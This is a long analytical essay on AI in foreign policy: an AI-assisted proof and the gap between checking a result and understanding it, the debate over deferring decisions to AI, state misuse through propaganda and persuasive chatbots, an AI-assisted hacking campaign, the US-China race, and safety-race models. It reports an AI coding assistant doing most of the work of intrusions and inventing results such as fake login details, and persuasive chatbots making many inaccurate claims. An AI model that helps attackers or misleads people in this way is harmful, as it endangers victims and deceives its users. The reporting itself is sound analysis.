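Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a further check at the University of Waterloo. An independent checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations (single definitions or proved statements) on which the results depend. A rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, which Anthropic staff and Claude posted on 25 November, also passed.

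Explaining the proof is going more slowly. By 22 November, mathematicians were already certain that the theorem was true but had barely started to learn why. Rubinstein's draft guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI tools, had reached 265 pages by then. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and some supporting estimates, then reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

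This looks like the gap between knowledge and understanding that Kissinger and his co-authors described in 2023, but it is narrower than they expected. People understand the theorem's statement, the rules of logic that each step must obey, and why a program that applies those rules can be trusted. Nobody has to trust Claude the way visitors to Delphi had to trust the oracle. The Wall Street Journal essay had named two virtues of Enlightenment knowledge, that each step was testable and teachable. The Riemann proof separates these virtues, since anybody with enough computing power can test every step, but Torres relays the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that distilling the ideas will take years.

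A readable proof is not always safer, either. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, readers who had used AI models were reporting problems in the argument, and Vakil added a note saying so.

A written explanation can also mislead people about what a computer has checked. In September OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the two do not correspond, so people were reading an argument the computer had not verified. Chatbot explanations have the same weakness, and their users usually have no verified version to consult.

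Mathematicians still care whether people understand the results. On 20 November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed that day's AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were, with the Riemann proof last. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a widespread feeling that proofs were always a stand-in for the real aim, human understanding, and have lost value now that machines can produce proofs without it. He wants universities to give academic credit for good explanations much as they have for new proofs. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that whoever proves a theorem owes the field an explanation, and accuses OpenAI of ignoring that duty in its mass releases.

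So far this counts against Kissinger's assumption that people will simply accept what the machine gives them. But mathematicians are an unusual group, who chose their work because they like to understand things. It is also unclear how long the habit will last if they are not rewarded for it. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether the discipline is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go.

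The bigger limit is that Kissinger's own field, foreign policy, has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. One question in the 2021 Wall Street Journal essay was whether a commander should heed an AI that recommends an action likely to cost lives. Nobody can write the correct answer in a formal language and have six programs confirm it. The commander can look at the system's record in similar past cases, if there are any, and at the reasons it gives, which may not be the real basis for its recommendation.

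### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

Five days after Alpöge's announcement, AI companies began arguing publicly about deference to machines. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people can, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if statistics show that the cars are safer. *The Age of AI* had made nearly the same case in 2021 with its remark about negligence.

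Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told *The New York Times* in February that society would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to keep agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

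Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026). He distinguished between AI that governs society, which he opposes, and AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks on the topic.

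The distinction between performing tasks and governing is useful, but some decisions don't fit it neatly. Driving is a task, while writing criminal law is governing. Deciding which patients get scarce treatment is partly both, and lives depend on it. Many small tasks can also add up to governing if officials approve whatever the system recommends because they can no longer judge it. Kissinger always had this gradual route in mind, rather than a deliberate decision to abandon human reason.

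Amodei's objection to rule by AI also differs from Kissinger's. Amodei's concern is legitimacy. He argues that society should not trade self-determination for efficiency, even if a central authority could decide more efficiently. Kissinger's concern was whether decisions could be explained. Better interpretability would therefore answer Kissinger's objection without resolving Amodei's, because a machine might explain its decisions perfectly and still have no right to make them. An elected government can also act lawfully on advice that none of its members understands, which would keep Amodei's democratic process intact but realize Kissinger's fear.

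Some AI leaders now describe the danger much as Kissinger did. Castro quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". Castro also reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari said his biggest fear was that within five to twenty years nobody would understand finance, politics or science any more, which worried him more than killer robots or an engineered virus.

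## Misuse by hostile states: propaganda, hacking and pathogens

Henry Kissinger expected people to stop reasoning because machines would make it unnecessary, whereas the misuse framing focuses on what an enemy might do with AI. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the first chapter of NSCAI's 2021 report, describes rival governments using AI to manipulate what Americans believe and do "in undetectable ways". It also warns that they could use AI for hacking and to engineer diseases.

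### A million individualized messages

NSCAI divides propaganda into message, audience and medium. AI can produce the message as text, a picture or a forged recording. It can pick the audience by building profiles of people's preferences, habits and beliefs. It also runs much of the medium, because ranking algorithms on social media determine which posts spread. The commission warns that while propagandists of the 20th century sent one powerful message to a million people, those using AI will send "a million individualized messages", each fitted to the target's digital life, emotional state and social network.

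The argument has four steps:

1. Rivals can collect detailed data about individual Americans.
2. AI can turn the data into a different message for each person.
3. A tailored message persuades better than a generic one.
4. Enough people will see and believe the messages to harm the country.

The commission has good evidence for the first step, such as the 2015 theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency. For the third step, it relies on the claim that AI is a powerful targeting tool, which it says "every advertiser and social media company knows". But advertisers often use targeting to find people who already want something, which is different from changing somebody's mind about politics.

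Propaganda is one of five threats in the chapter:

| Threat | What the commission feared | What it wanted from the government |
|---|---|---|
| Information operations | AI-made propaganda that exploits social divisions | A 24-hour task force, and research on spotting forgeries and proving where media came from |
| Data harvesting | Rivals combining bought and stolen data to track, manipulate and coerce people | Rules that treat personal data as a security asset |
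| Cyberattacks | Faster, stealthier and more automated intrusions | AI-enabled defences and a joint operations centre |
| Attacks on AI systems | Poisoned training data, stolen models, inputs that fool a system | A national assurance framework, and teams that try to break the government's own systems |
| Biotechnology | A pathogen engineered for lethality or to target a genetic profile | A broader biodefence strategy, and warnings about China's collection of genetic data |

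NSCAI acknowledges that rivals can already hack networks, steal data and interfere in elections without AI, but it expects AI to change these attacks "in kind and in degree". In a footnote, it compares the danger to the Cold War strategy of aiming nuclear weapons at an enemy's cities and economy. This comparison securitizes false posts and stolen data by putting them in the same class as threats to national survival, although the remedies NSCAI proposes are much milder.

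### Cheap attacks and forged videos

Much of this was already in print. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) reported on a workshop held in Oxford the year before. Its 26 authors included Paul Scharre and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. It considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

Brundage and colleagues' central argument is that AI can make attacks cheaper. An attacker usually has to choose between reaching many people and fooling each one. For example, a fraudulent email works better if the sender has studied the victim's job and friends, but that research takes skilled labour. If software does the research and the writing, the attacker can do both. More people can then afford to attack, they can attack more often, and they can target victims who were once not worth the trouble. Brundage and colleagues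 apply this argument to governments as well as criminals, and to propaganda as well as fraud. In one of their scenarios, AI sends personalized disinformation to voters in swing districts.

The team acknowledged that it knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. But security researchers had built demonstrations, including a system that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests and got many people to click a link.

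In *Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War* (*Foreign Affairs*, January/February 2019), the law professors Chesney and Citron warned about forged video and audio. They explained that deepfakes came from pairs of neural networks, in which one makes forgeries, the other tries to spot them, and both improve through the competition. They worried most about timing. A fake video of Emmanuel Macron admitting to corruption, for example, could have spread too fast for anyone to disprove it if it had been released 24 hours before the 2017 French election.

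They also described a subtler harm, the "liar's dividend". Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a real recording can call it fake. *Disinformation on Steroids*, Chesney and Citron's brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, admits that public warnings about deepfakes make this worse. The brief fits the misuse framing more closely than the essay does. It gives the hypothetical example of a spy agency slipping a forged recording directly to a foreign leader, and recommends sanctions and, in serious cases, cyber operations against the state responsible.

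The essay is more pessimistic about remedies. Forgers learn from each new detection method what to fix next, and a system for certifying real footage would need every phone maker and platform to cooperate. Chesney and Citron conclude that democracies will have to "learn how to live with lies".

### GPT-3 as a propagandist

In 2020, OpenAI gave selected researchers access to GPT-3, so analysts could test the claim about messages directly. For *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), McGuffie and Newhouse, who worked at a terrorism research centre of the Middlebury Institute in California, prompted the model with material typical of extremist groups. They took their examples from the first or second attempt to avoid showing only the best output.

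GPT-2, the previous model, needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training to produce convincing manifestos, and could then write little else. GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt. It gave neutral and mostly correct answers to questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory, but after three slanted examples it answered the same questions the way a believer would. It could also continue a neo-Nazi forum thread in several voices and write antisemitic text in Russian.

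McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong and worried more about unregulated copies. Their tests show that GPT-3 could imitate extremists, but not that it could recruit anyone, which depends on how readers respond.

CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) tested GPT-3 on six tasks from real disinformation campaigns, and also tested how readers responded. GPT-3 was best at producing many short posts on one theme, such as climate-change denial. It also did reasonably well at expanding a headline into a story, rewriting news with a new slant and imitating QAnon's cryptic style. When a person selected and edited its output, it could write credible messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups within minutes.

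The sixth job was persuasion. The share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 wrote and people selected. The CSET analyst Micah Musser acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* that nobody knew how long the effect would last. It is also unclear whether five messages by a competent human writer would have had the same effect.

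Stanford University's AI institute describes a later survey experiment that made roughly that comparison (Stanford HAI, 2024). Americans read either articles from real covert foreign campaigns or articles GPT-3 wrote on the same six topics, and GPT-3's were nearly as persuasive. On this evidence, GPT-3 offered propagandists a way to save labour more than a way to be more persuasive, as one would expect from Brundage and colleagues' argument about cost.

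The best forecast was published in January 2023, slightly too late to count as one because ChatGPT was already public. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) drew on a workshop that OpenAI, CSET and Stanford researchers had held in October 2021. It predicted that cheap text would attract more propagandists, help firms that sell propaganda for hire, and make campaigns harder to spot, since investigators often find them through copied wording. It also predicted chatbots that would try to persuade people one at a time. One of the questions it left open was when easy-to-use text generators would reach the public.

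### The elections of 2024

The 2024 US election was the first with AI generators in wide public use. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns, and many of these laws required labels on synthetic media close to the vote.

The expected flood of AI-generated propaganda did not appear in the 2024 elections. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) cites figures from the *Financial Times*. The Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces of AI content in that summer's British, French and EU elections. In the United States, the News Literacy Project collected nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the presidential race and linked 6% of them to generative AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined every case in a database kept by *Wired*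 and found that half were not deceptive.

These counts are good evidence that election-eve forgeries are uncommon, but weaker evidence about AI-written text. A forged video attracts attention and fact-checkers, but a paragraph written by an LLM looks like any other, so some of the remaining 94% may have come from AI without anyone noticing. The counts also don't cover private conversations with chatbots.

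The warning about the liar's dividend, that politicians could escape blame by calling real evidence fake, has held up better. PetaPixel also reports that social media users were more likely to mistake a real photo for an AI image than the reverse. A politician would need that kind of doubt to escape blame, though the finding doesn't show that any has done so.

The framing also affected which victims the strategists noticed. The Munich Security Conference cites an estimate that about 90% of deepfakes are sexual images of women made without their consent, and says people increasingly use such fakes to drive women out of politics and public life. Chesney and Citron mentioned these forgeries in 2019, but then moved on to the uses they considered most frightening, in politics and international affairs.

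### Chatbots that argue

NSCAI's third step, that tailored messages persuade better, did not get a large test until 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people no chatbot had tried to persuade.

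The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. To test personalization, the team gave some models the participant's starting view and reasons, and in some versions nine further facts such as age, gender and party. This added less than half a point. Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |
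| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

A profile of the target, which NSCAI feared most, was therefore the least useful. The commission was partly right about individual messages, though, because a chatbot replies to whatever the person has just said, making every conversation individual even if the model knows nothing about the user beforehand. A rival would need a good chatbot more than stolen personnel records. Those records may still be useful for blackmail or recruiting spies, which these experiments did not examine.

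Smaller studies disagree about personalization. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that people rated messages matching their own ideology as more persuasive, although the effect on donations was only about $2 in $100. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for tailored or interactive messages over generic ones. Its result for interactive messages conflicts with the larger study.

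Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with every advantage they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. In their first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

About 30% of the factual claims made by the most persuasive setups were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Yet when the team told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. The models seem to persuade by making many claims, with errors as a side effect. This is a problem for the commission's plan to fund research on detecting forgeries, because a foreign chatbot could persuade people with mostly true statements.

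Other experiments compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two, with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, conversations with a chatbot raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. Chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement, a figure the researchers adjusted from an earlier study. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for real candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. These chatbots also had larger effects than video advertisements typically do.

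But an advertisement takes less than a minute and reaches people who didn't ask for it. The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' first experiment typically wrote about 600 words to somebody who had signed up for a survey. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory will be getting people to sit through a long political argument with a machine.

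The fourth step of NSCAI's argument, that enough people will see and believe the messages, is still the weakest. Commercial assistants already have the audience a foreign propagandist would have to find, so Chen and colleagues worry about someone gaining control of the systems people already consult for political information.

### Hacking and disease

The prediction about hacking was more accurate, though one of the commission's arguments for it was weak. NSCAI warned about malware that keeps changing its form, but added that such malware already made up more than 90% of malicious program files. Because this malware became that common before AI had much to do with it, it is poor evidence of what AI would add. The commission argued more convincingly that machine learning could help at every stage of an attack.

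In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. The AI also invented results, including login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

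Three months earlier, the company had described a criminal who used the same product to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. Brundage and colleagues had expected this kind of misuse, in which smaller groups could do work that once took a skilled team.

Biology is much harder to judge. NSCAI feared that a state might design an unusually deadly pathogen, perhaps one aimed at people with certain genes. Much of its discussion concerns China's genetic databases and the company BGI. Since 2025, however, AI laboratories have mainly worried that a chatbot could help someone with little training make a known kind of weapon.

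In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give such people significant help. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither company was reporting an attack. Their decisions support the commission's view that AI could make biological weapons more dangerous, but not its emphasis on rival states and genetic targeting.

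### Who supplied the tools

The evidence so far best supports the commission's prediction of automated hacking and least supports its prediction of propaganda built on personal profiles. The source of the attackers' AI surprised the strategists most.

NSCAI wrote about systems that adversaries would create. CSET judged that China and Russia could easily deploy something like GPT-3 and could almost certainly train their own, though with more difficulty. CSET was right about China, which now produces some of the world's best models. But the Chinese group in Anthropic's account and the criminal both used a product that an American company sells by subscription, so neither needed a national AI programme.

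Some earlier writers had come closer. Chesney and Citron noted in 2019 that commercial and even free deepfake services were already on the market. Brundage and colleagues had suggested that central access might be a safeguard, since customers would use a model on the provider's computers without holding a copy. Central access did help against the Claude Code campaign, because Anthropic could see what the group was doing and close its accounts, though only after some of the break-ins.

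Central access works less well against propaganda. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbots argued the assigned side every time. That was acceptable, since people have good reasons to ask for the case against a minimum wage. A company that sees only the request can't easily tell a student or a campaign volunteer from a foreign agent.

A propagandist can also avoid the companies. Hackenburg and colleagues took a freely available model small enough to run on a laptop and used a second model to choose its most persuasive replies. With this help, the small model was at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. No provider can monitor a model that runs on the propagandist's own machine, so NSCAI's 24-hour centre would have to find the conversations some other way.

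## The race with China

Foreign-policy writers worried about which country would have the better AI, as well as how a hostile state might misuse it. In writing on the race, the rival was nearly always China. But one much-quoted line came from Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, who told students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". By April 2019 this view was commonplace in the world's capitals, according to CNAS (2019), and more than a dozen governments had announced AI initiatives.

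### The argument for winning

Several authors built the case over several years. Put together, it has six steps:

1. AI brings economic and military power.
2. Leads in AI compound, so the country in front tends to pull further ahead.
3. China has a plan to take the lead.
4. China has more data than the United States, and its companies work more closely with the government.
5. China's government would use its lead against American interests.
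6. The United States must therefore win.

Few people dispute the first step of the argument, that technology can shift power between countries. Scharre (2021), a critic of the race framing, gives some of the best evidence for it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. In 1790, Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing, and China had about a third. By 1900, Europe had industrialized and held 62%, while China had 6% and India less than 2%. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land.

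The argument depends mostly on its second step, that leads in AI compound. If they did not, a country that fell behind could catch up later. NSCAI asserts in its executive summary that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", but offers no evidence there. The venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, had described how this might work for companies in his book *AI Superpowers*. *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a 2018 review of the book by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, summarizes the mechanism: a company with more users collects more data, which helps it make a better product, which attracts more users. It is much less clear that countries or armies work this way.

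In the summer of 2017, China published a plan to match the AI industries of the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. American commentary sometimes made this sound more imminent than it was. CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) reported that China meant to lead the world by 2025, although the plan set that goal for 2030.

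In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of its final report, NSCAI lists China's research papers, telecoms networks and technology investors. It then says openly that none of this would be a security concern if China did not have a "single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests". So the commission's argument depends on who governs China as well as on how good its AI is.

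### Allison and Schmidt's scorecard

Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt made the fullest case for the race in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020). They wanted to "sound an alarm", and they described China as a full-spectrum peer of the United States in commercial and security uses of AI. Their evidence included these comparisons:

- WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, and Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States.
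- Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 international facial-recognition contest.
- Of every ten venture-capital dollars that went into AI in 2018, five went to Chinese start-ups and four to American ones.
- China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018.
- China produced 185,000 computer-science graduates a year, and the United States 65,000.

Several of these figures measure something other than AI. WeChat Pay's success shows that Chinese shoppers paid by phone, while many Americans were content with credit cards. Allison and Schmidt also count gold medals in a programming contest for secondary-school students. They admit that patents vary in quality and that China still trailed in breakthrough papers. Those caveats turned out to be a more useful warning than the payment figures.

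They forecast that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years, after which China would "catch up and pass us quickly". They also gave a more careful forecast. China's data would give it the advantage if the next decade was mostly about putting existing AI to use, but the United States would have the advantage if progress came from breakthroughs, because it could recruit researchers from the whole world.

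The date by which China was predicted to overtake the United States in AI kept getting later, which made the warning hard to prove wrong. In 2017, Schmidt said that China would catch up by 2020 and be better by 2025. His 2020 essay with Allison said that China would pull ahead some time after 2025, and in 2021 his commission said that China could take the lead within a decade. None of these forecasts was absurd, and the last two assumed that current trends would continue.

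Allison and Schmidt were less confident about where the race would lead. They could find no stopping point for AI like the nuclear stalemate, in which neither side could attack without destroying itself. They recalled that in 1945 President Truman had asked his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, to consider sharing the atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union, and wondered whether the United States and China should explore something comparable. Though sceptical that superintelligent machines would bring catastrophe, they did not dismiss the possibility. They called for the United States to win the race and for both countries to consider limiting it.

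Winning the race, as they urged, would also not necessarily address their fear that AI would help the Communist Party control 1.4 billion people. A government can watch its citizens with adequate cameras and software, even if another country has better technology. An American lead might limit China's power abroad without making anyone in China freer.

### The Saudi Arabia of data

Much of the case for the fourth step came from Lee's book. According to Fortune's summary (2018), Lee argued that China would overtake the United States within a decade and that smaller countries would be forced to align with one of two technological blocs.

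Lee thought two changes favoured China. AI was moving from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, because deep learning was the big breakthrough and the remaining work was to turn it into products. It was also moving from an age of expertise to an age of data. Once a company had enough computing power and competent engineers, the amount of data it had would determine how well its systems worked. China had more internet users than the United States and Europe combined, so Lee called it the Saudi Arabia of data.

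Zwetsloot and colleagues admired much of the book but rejected both claims. They pointed out that deep learning had grown from decades of small and medium-sized innovations, and that more were coming. If so, laboratories doing fundamental research would keep moving ahead of companies that only applied old methods.

They had an even stronger objection to comparing data with oil. Oil can fuel almost any engine, while a dataset mostly helps with questions about the same kind of data. Records of what Chinese readers click on can help a company predict their next clicks, but are much less useful to a navy trying to find submarines. Even within Tencent, which owns WeChat, departments struggled to combine their data.

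Zwetsloot and colleagues also doubted that closeness to the state was such an advantage. Other analysts had cited China's $150 billion semiconductor fund as proof that it could build strategic industries. Zwetsloot and colleagues replied that the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014. South Korea's Samsung had spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone.

### Scharre's spending test

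Other critics objected to the comparison with an arms race. Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher, called it inaccurate and potentially dangerous in an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). AI is many technologies, and most of their uses are probably not military. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) argued that a mixture of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better than an arms-race approach.

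Scharre tried to settle the matter with a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that an arms race involves abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more rival states at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, spending grows by more than 10% a year, and sometimes by 20% to 25%.

Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, out of a budget of more than $700 billion. That is about 0.7%, which he considered far too little to count as an arms race.

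His conclusion is probably right, but a share of the budget is not a growth rate, so the figure doesn't apply Wallace's test directly. It needs another step. Suppose the rest of a $700 billion budget grows at the normal 5%, and AI alone has to push total growth up to 10%. AI spending would have to supply an extra 5% of the budget, or $35 billion, on top of its own normal growth. If AI's share of the budget is *a*, its spending must multiply in one year by

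$$1.05 + \frac{0.05}{a}$$

If *a* is 5/700, the answer is about eight, so the Pentagon would have had to raise its AI research budget from $5 billion to about $40 billion in a single year.

In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget. At that share, AI spending would have to grow about sixfold in a year to push total growth over Wallace's threshold. The two figures may not cover the same things, since the older one counted only research and development, and officials cannot count AI the way they count ships. Still, AI would have to take up a much larger share of the budget before it could cause an arms race in Wallace's sense.

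The test cannot detect a race confined to AI. If the Pentagon's AI research budget had risen by half, from $5 billion to $7.5 billion, total military spending would have grown by less than 0.4%. Anyone alarmed by such a rise would need a different test. Wallace also required fast growth on both sides, but Scharre gave no figure for China.

Scharre acknowledged that private companies do most of the investing in AI. He thought this further weakened the arms-race label, because most of that money does not go into weapons. He was right, but the dominance of private investment also makes military budgets a poor guide to how hard two countries are competing in AI as a whole. Scharre accepted that countries might well be in a race to adopt AI across their economies.

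### The security dilemma

Scharre thought military AI was better described as a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and lead them to respond. Neither side needs to want a war. Each may believe that its own weapons are defensive and that the other's prove bad intentions.

The political scientist Charles Glaser asked why a state should worry about making an aggressive neighbour less secure, since doing so may deter an attack. But if the neighbour responds, both states may spend more and end up with the same balance as before, or they may make war worse. Scharre gave the example of poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither army gained much. Scharre feared that AI could do similar harm by speeding up combat beyond human control.

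He also feared that armies would field AI systems before testing them properly. He cited the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

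The Osprey's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The example is therefore less relevant to races between countries, but it is also more worrying because it shows that an armed service can cut corners without any race. A belief that China was about to field a better system would add to existing pressures.

That belief can do damage even if it is false. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI as one. Either could encourage people to skimp on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. The 2019 CNAS article went further, saying the real danger for each country was the perception of a race rather than falling behind.

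That claim was too strong, because a country can both rush out unsafe systems and fall behind a hostile rival, and avoiding one danger does nothing about the other. Scharre's later advice was more practical. He said American officials should stop talking about an AI arms race, test their own systems thoroughly, and explain to other governments why doing the same is in their interest. He credited NSCAI with combining competition and caution, since it had asked for better testing and for work with allies on international standards for AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commission also proposed regular high-level talks with China on emerging technologies.

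### A model of the trade between speed and safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), three researchers at Oxford, had already modeled the race to the bottom mathematically. Their paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, describes teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI, but the model applies equally well to countries.

Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

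A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, one of which leads by 0.3. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.3. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − 0.3 to the second team, while staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can raise its safety until the two are equal. For any lead Δ, that happens at

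$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

with a maximum of 1. At full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. At half that enmity, its safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%.

An example shows why the leader cannot do better. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader tries a safety level of 0.8. The second team can win by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.5. Winning that way is worth about 0.5 to it, while staying behind is worth only 0.4, so it takes the risk.

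The same formula gives the risk for other leads:

| Lead in capability | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

People who want the United States to stay well ahead of China can cite this table to show that a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. Those who prefer diplomacy can answer that halving enmity does more than raising the lead from 0.3 to 0.5. Neither side can use the table to defend skipping tests to get ahead, because skipping tests is what causes the disasters.

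Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose that teams at full enmity draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1. If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If there are two teams and both know both capabilities, the chance averages 67%, because a team that sees a close rival will take fewer safety precautions. Scharre's proposal that governments share their testing procedures is compatible with this finding, since sharing them would reveal information about safety and not necessarily about capability.

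The percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume a single finish line, a prize that only the winner gets, and a disaster that everyone considers equally bad. Each team makes one choice, and more safety always means less speed. In practice, an army also wants weapons that work, so some testing improves its position. The model helps show why a team that would prefer to be careful may still take risks.

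Different assumptions can reverse the effect of a close race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that may deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the two sides are very hostile and the weaker one is fairly close behind, the weaker side will gamble on an unsafe system to gain an advantage. Once it has caught up, it has less reason to gamble, so the shared risk falls. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader is in most danger when the race is level. A policymaker would have to know which model was closer to the truth to judge whether a narrowing gap reduced the risk.

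### What the AI of 2026 did to the forecasts

In December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Schmidt's 2017 forecast that China would be better at AI than the United States by 2025 was wrong about LLMs, though China may still lead in some of the products on his and Allison's list, such as facial recognition and commercial drones.

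The argument about data held up poorly once LLMs arrived. Lee and his readers were thinking of systems that learn from records of behaviour, such as purchases, journeys and faces. LLMs first learn from huge amounts of ordinary writing, much of it on the public internet. Teaching a model to write a computer program doesn't require the payment records of 900 million people. Zwetsloot and colleagues were right that data helps mainly with questions closely related to it, and this mattered even more once the leading systems were trained on text.

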